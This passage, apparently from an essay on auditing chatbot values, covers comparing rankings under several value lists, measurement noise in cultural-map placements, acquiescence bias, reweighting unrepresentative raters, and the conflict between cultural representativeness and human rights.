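The procedure has four steps:

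1. Before seeing any results, choose at least three lists with different origins. Write down the conclusions to test and which categories count towards each.
2. Collect each model's answers once.
3. Label all the answers with every list, using the same labeller throughout.
4. Report the lists on which each conclusion holds, and read the answers behind any reversal.

In an invented example, two chatbots answer the same 1,000 questions. The main considerations in their replies are:

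| Main consideration | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Practical information | 45% | 25% |
| Kindness | 10% | 25% |
| Duty to parents | 30% | 5% |
| Fairness | 5% | 30% |
| Safety | 10% | 15% |

In List 1, only kindness falls under care for others, and duty to parents falls under tradition. In List 2, kindness and duty to parents both fall under care. List 3 has a broad care category that also includes fairness, and safety advice falls under information.

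| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A 45%, B 25% | A 45%, B 25% | A 55%, B 40% |
| Care for others | A 10%, B 25% | A 40%, B 30% | A 45%, B 60% |

Model A leads on information with all three lists, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Two of the lists also give the same ranking on care, but List 2 reverses it. The majority doesn't settle which model ranks higher on care, because the definition most of the lists use isn't necessarily the right one. An auditor who read the replies would see that A talks about parents while B talks about kindness and fairness, which is more useful to know than either ranking.

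Rankings of real models reverse too. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias, found that 9 of 28 pairs of models switched order when the task changed. It also found 10.5% instability across three wordings of a prompt, and 6.3% even when the requests were identical. An auditor should therefore label the same sample twice with the same list to measure how much the results vary between identical runs.

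Using one labeller for every list matters because the effect of changing labellers can be mistaken for the effect of changing lists. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had several language models evaluate the same set of answers about medical treatment. Different evaluators sometimes led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. An auditor with the resources could repeat the whole procedure with a second labeller. This would be a small multiverse analysis, in which researchers rerun a study under every combination of defensible choices. Three lists, two labellers and two sets of instructions would make 12 versions. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applied the method to a study based on text analysis and found that computational failures were much more common than the literature suggests. The auditor should therefore also report any versions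 that didn't run.

Some tools already exist. *Value Compass Benchmarks* lets users rank 33 models under four value systems, but it generates separate test questions for each value, so a reversed ranking could come from the questions instead of the list. *MoVa* (2025) is closer to what an auditor needs because it classifies existing text under four frameworks. One framework, Morality-as-Cooperation, has a category for family, which would fit the chatbot's advice to stay near a frail father better than Schwartz's conformity does. Software seems to label text about equally well under more than one framework. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 people checked a model's labels on 120 dilemmas and agreed with 80.3% of the labels based on moral foundations and 83.5% of the labels based on Schwartz's values.

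Agreement between lists means less if they derive from the same source, as the benchmarks based on Schwartz's questionnaires do. Rescoring also cannot reveal a value, such as *qeirat*, that every list lacks.

### Counting the answers that fit no value

A "none of these" label can reveal some of these shared gaps if the auditor reports how often labellers use it. But people rarely go outside a list when someone reads them the options, so a better way is to ask labellers a yes-or-no question about each value and count the answers that get a no for every value.

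Wu and Piper did this with the morals that people and models drew from stories. They used MoVa's method to check the morals for each of Schwartz's ten values.

| Labeller | People's morals with none of the ten values | Models' morals with none of the ten values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The two labellers disagree greatly about how many of the human morals fall outside the list, so neither percentage is a good estimate by itself. But both found that people's morals fell outside it far more often than models' did. A comparison limited to the ten values would therefore cover almost all of the models' morals but leave out up to a third of people's.

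Of the five scoring methods that Chetvergov and colleagues compared, four found no value in about 3% or 4% of the free-text answers, and the fifth found none in 47%. A high rate could mean that the list lacks the values expressed, that the answers express none, or that the labeller missed them. Someone has to read a sample of these answers to find out which, and may also find values that could be added to the list.

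### When scores can be combined

Auditors who use several kinds of test often average the results into one profile. Chetvergov and colleagues proposed a rule for when this is justified. They took 5,144 situations from four existing datasets and put each to the models in three ways. The model rated proposed replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies in both orders, and wrote a reply of its own. The rule allows an auditor to combine the resulting profiles only if they meet these conditions:

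- Coverage: in each of the four datasets, at least 80% of the answers are usable, and they cover at least 80 situations.
- Transfer: a model's profiles from two methods resemble each other more when they concern the same situation than when they concern two situations picked at random.
- Consistency: the result is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, points the same way in at least three datasets, and doesn't reverse when any one dataset is left out.

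None of the 35 model configurations qualified. Averaging would hide differences like those in GLM-4.7, which put stimulation and benevolence first in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence first in its choices, and security and achievement first in its free replies. Across models, the typical correlation was 0.73 between the profiles from ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between those from ratings and free replies.

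The scoring software partly explains why every configuration failed. The main scoring method found no value in 47% of free replies, which makes 80% coverage hard to reach. Of the 35 configurations, 15 were base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and the study included no proprietary models. Results were better on a narrower test that needed no value labels, where a model's ratings predicted its later choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with enough data. An auditor could report that result for those ten without claiming that each has a single set of values.

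### How much of a model's position is noise

The two dimensions in *GYROval*, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression, come from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map of countries. Researchers often put language models on it too, and report which country each model resembles. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked whether models' answers are steady enough for this. They put the map's ten survey questions to 12 models, in English, and measured three kinds of variation for each question:

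- $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, the spread of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt ten times.
- $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent.
- $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, the spread between the average answers of different models.

They then calculated

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

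A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. This happened in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers (42%). GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one. The researchers couldn't measure Claude Sonnet 4.6's random variation and entered it as zero, so its true ratios may be higher.

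The broad finding that models lean Western still held. All ten models that could be placed on the map, including those from Chinese developers, were on the self-expression side. Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from this test that models lean towards self-expression, but not that a particular model thinks like a Dutch person.

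The other two models had no position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. These refusals fall on the questions that best separate cultures, so the missing data isn't random. Refusals also can't be counted as consistent answers, because a model that always refused would then look perfectly reliable. The problem is common. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research that found refusal rates near 30% on standard questionnaires.

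The ratio is a flawed pass mark because it depends on which other models are in the test. Suppose a model's noise on a question is 0.9 and the spread between models is 0.8. The ratio is 1.1, so the model fails. If the researchers add one very unusual model and the spread rises to 1.2, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the first model passes, though its answers haven't changed. The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging over 30 wordings would reduce the noise by a factor of up to $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, if the wordings' effects were independent. If an auditor uses only one tone, averaging doesn't reduce the effect of that tone, because it is in every answer.

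The results may not hold for the newest systems, because companies have released several stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent one tested. The stable rankings in *GYROval* suggest that comparing models with one another is safer than comparing a model with a country. The same paper cites an experiment in which swapping the order of the options gave GPT-4 slightly better agreement (62.5%) than asking more often in the same order (60.9%) with the same budget. Tests based on decisions may also be steadier. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording the prompt moderately affected the values models reported on a questionnaire but hardly affected their choices in concrete scenarios.

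### Steady answers that measure the wrong thing

Nguyen and Ahmad point out that their ratio measures reliability, not validity. A model could give the same answer every time for reasons unrelated to values, such as a tendency to agree.

Reversed items, which the MFQ-2 lacks, can expose that habit. Suppose a questionnaire has items like "Tradition matters to me" and others like "I care little for tradition". Let $\theta$ be how much a respondent really values tradition and $b$ be the respondent's tendency to agree with anything. The average answer to the first kind of item is roughly $b + \theta$, and to the second kind $b - \theta$. If the two traits are independent, the covariance of the averages across respondents is

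$$\operatorname{Cov}(b+\theta,\; b-\theta) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The covariance is negative when respondents differ mainly in how much they value tradition, and positive when they differ mainly in how readily they agree. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this test to a 300-item personality questionnaire, comparing 56 models with 20,993 people, and reached the conclusion in its title. The algebra isn't specific to personality, so an auditor could run the same test on any value questionnaire with items worded both for and against a value.

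Such habits also weaken the evidence when an audit uses several questionnaires instead of rescoring one set of answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires designed for humans to 50 models and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. If two questionnaires both rank one model above another, both may be measuring that dimension.

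### Correcting for who answered

Many audits compare models with people or rely on people's ratings, and those people are rarely a representative sample. Survey researchers usually correct for this by reweighting, or counting each person from an underrepresented group more heavily. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose two groups, North and South, each make up half the population, but 80 of an auditor's 100 raters are from North. Suppose also that 10% of the northern raters and 60% of the southern raters call a chatbot's reply disrespectful. The unweighted average is 20%. Weighting each northerner by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each southerner by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 raises the average to 35%, the correct figure for an equal mix.

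The correction costs precision. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{156.25} = 64$$

The auditor paid 100 raters, but the estimate is only as precise as one from 64. Weighting also assumes that the 20 southerners resemble other southerners. If all 20 are students in the capital, weighting uses their answers to represent farmers as well.

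Weighting cannot restore a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. Suppose there is also an island group that makes up a fifth of the population but has no raters, while North and South make up two fifths each. The weighted average for North and South is still 35%, but the figure for the whole population could be anywhere from 28%, if no islanders mind the reply, to 48%, if they all do. An auditor can report that range but needs answers from islanders to narrow it.

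Safety research has many such gaps. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets of safety ratings that record both the raters' demographics and where they come from. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified, and in one of those, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone. The other 1,054 lack the information needed to calculate weights by culture.

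In six of the eight datasets, raters' cultural zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Zone explained only about 5% of the differences between raters on average, but it can determine how a particular comment is rated. None of eight raters from secular countries with high self-expression found a comment berating the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but all five from traditional countries with high self-expression did.

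To count such cases, Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into quarters. For each item, they estimated the probability $H_q$ that most people in quarter $q$ would call it unsafe, and calculated

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} \left(1 - H_{q'}\right)$$

This is the probability that quarter $q$ alone would object. An item counted as culturally sensitive if the probability exceeded 0.5. About 10% of items met this threshold in most datasets, and about 3% overall met a stricter threshold of 0.7. In the dataset with the most such items, 60% of them were judged unsafe only by raters from countries with traditional and survival values.

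Some of these items probably qualified by chance. If two groups of three raters had identical attitudes, and each rater had a 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, about 17% of items would still count as culturally sensitive under the 0.5 rule. The four datasets that supplied nearly all the cases averaged 26 to 52 raters per item, so chance results are less likely there, but items that divide people evenly remain a problem with any number of raters. Shuffling the raters' cultural labels and counting again would show how many cases to expect from chance.

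Language models may not be reliable substitutes for missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the one dataset with all four quarters, the models did not reliably beat a rule that called everything unsafe. These were fairly small models, so larger ones might do better. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with Lithuanians who had answered questionnaires about work. On one questionnaire, ten models' answers matched the structure of the human answers no better than chance, even in cases that passed the usual standard. Models were more useful for finding items on which cultures were likely to disagree, which an auditor could then send to people.

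### Is a more representative list a better one?

All these corrections assume that an audit should reflect more people's values, but someone could object that popular values aren't necessarily good. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. Few people would want a chatbot to become more accepting of wife-beating for the sake of balance.

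*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tried to measure this conflict. The researchers had five models answer the survey's questions and compared the answers with those of people in each country. Three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The researchers report that answers from the models least aligned with WEIRD countries were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. In the table, a higher number in the second column means a model's answers were closer to those of Western countries. The last four columns show the percentage of answers judged to violate each document.

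| Model | Western alignment | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The gap of two to four percentage points appears only against GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which the researchers call the most WEIRD model, did almost exactly as well as Qwen under the Universal Declaration. The researchers also scored the same answers against four charters. GPT-4 has the fewest violations under all four, so its lead doesn't depend on which charter is used. But BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, does worse than GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration and slightly better under each regional charter. (The 16.7 may be a misprint, since the researchers name Llama-3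 as the worst model under all three regional charters.) GPT-4 was also the most capable of the five models, which could explain its lead without any reference to Western values.

The measure also has problems. One question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. Answering "fairly often" counted as a violation of political rights, although that answer describes an abuse without approving of it. To check the judges, two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand. The judges were right about 91% of the time, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would be right 86% of the time. The researchers disagreed with each other mainly about gender equality and discrimination, the subjects of their most striking examples. They acknowledge that such judgments are often subjective, and propose a smaller set of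 questions with clear legal or ethical relevance.

So the study is weak evidence that less Western models are worse for human rights. But the objection doesn't depend on the study, because the survey answers about wife-beating are real. There are several replies to the objection.

Including a value such as *qeirat* in an audit doesn't endorse it. The objection that it does has more force when developers use the audit's results as a target for training.

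Another reply is that a country's most common answer isn't everyone's view. Nearly a quarter of the Tajik respondents rejected wife-beating outright, which an average doesn't show. Representing people in Tajikistan could mean paying attention to that disagreement instead of copying the majority. It could also mean adding values such as hospitality or filial piety without accepting every norm that is common there.

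A model that leans Western doesn't necessarily respect rights. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. Anyone who uses a narrow list because its values seem better is making a moral choice, and should defend it openly rather than let the list depend on which journals happened to be searched.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written principles that include human rights, with input from the public, but expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. An auditor can at least report separately whose values a model's answers resemble and which answers breach a stated standard. For example, an audit could report that a chatbot often tells men to protect their sisters from strangers' messages, and how many of those replies ignore what the sister wants.
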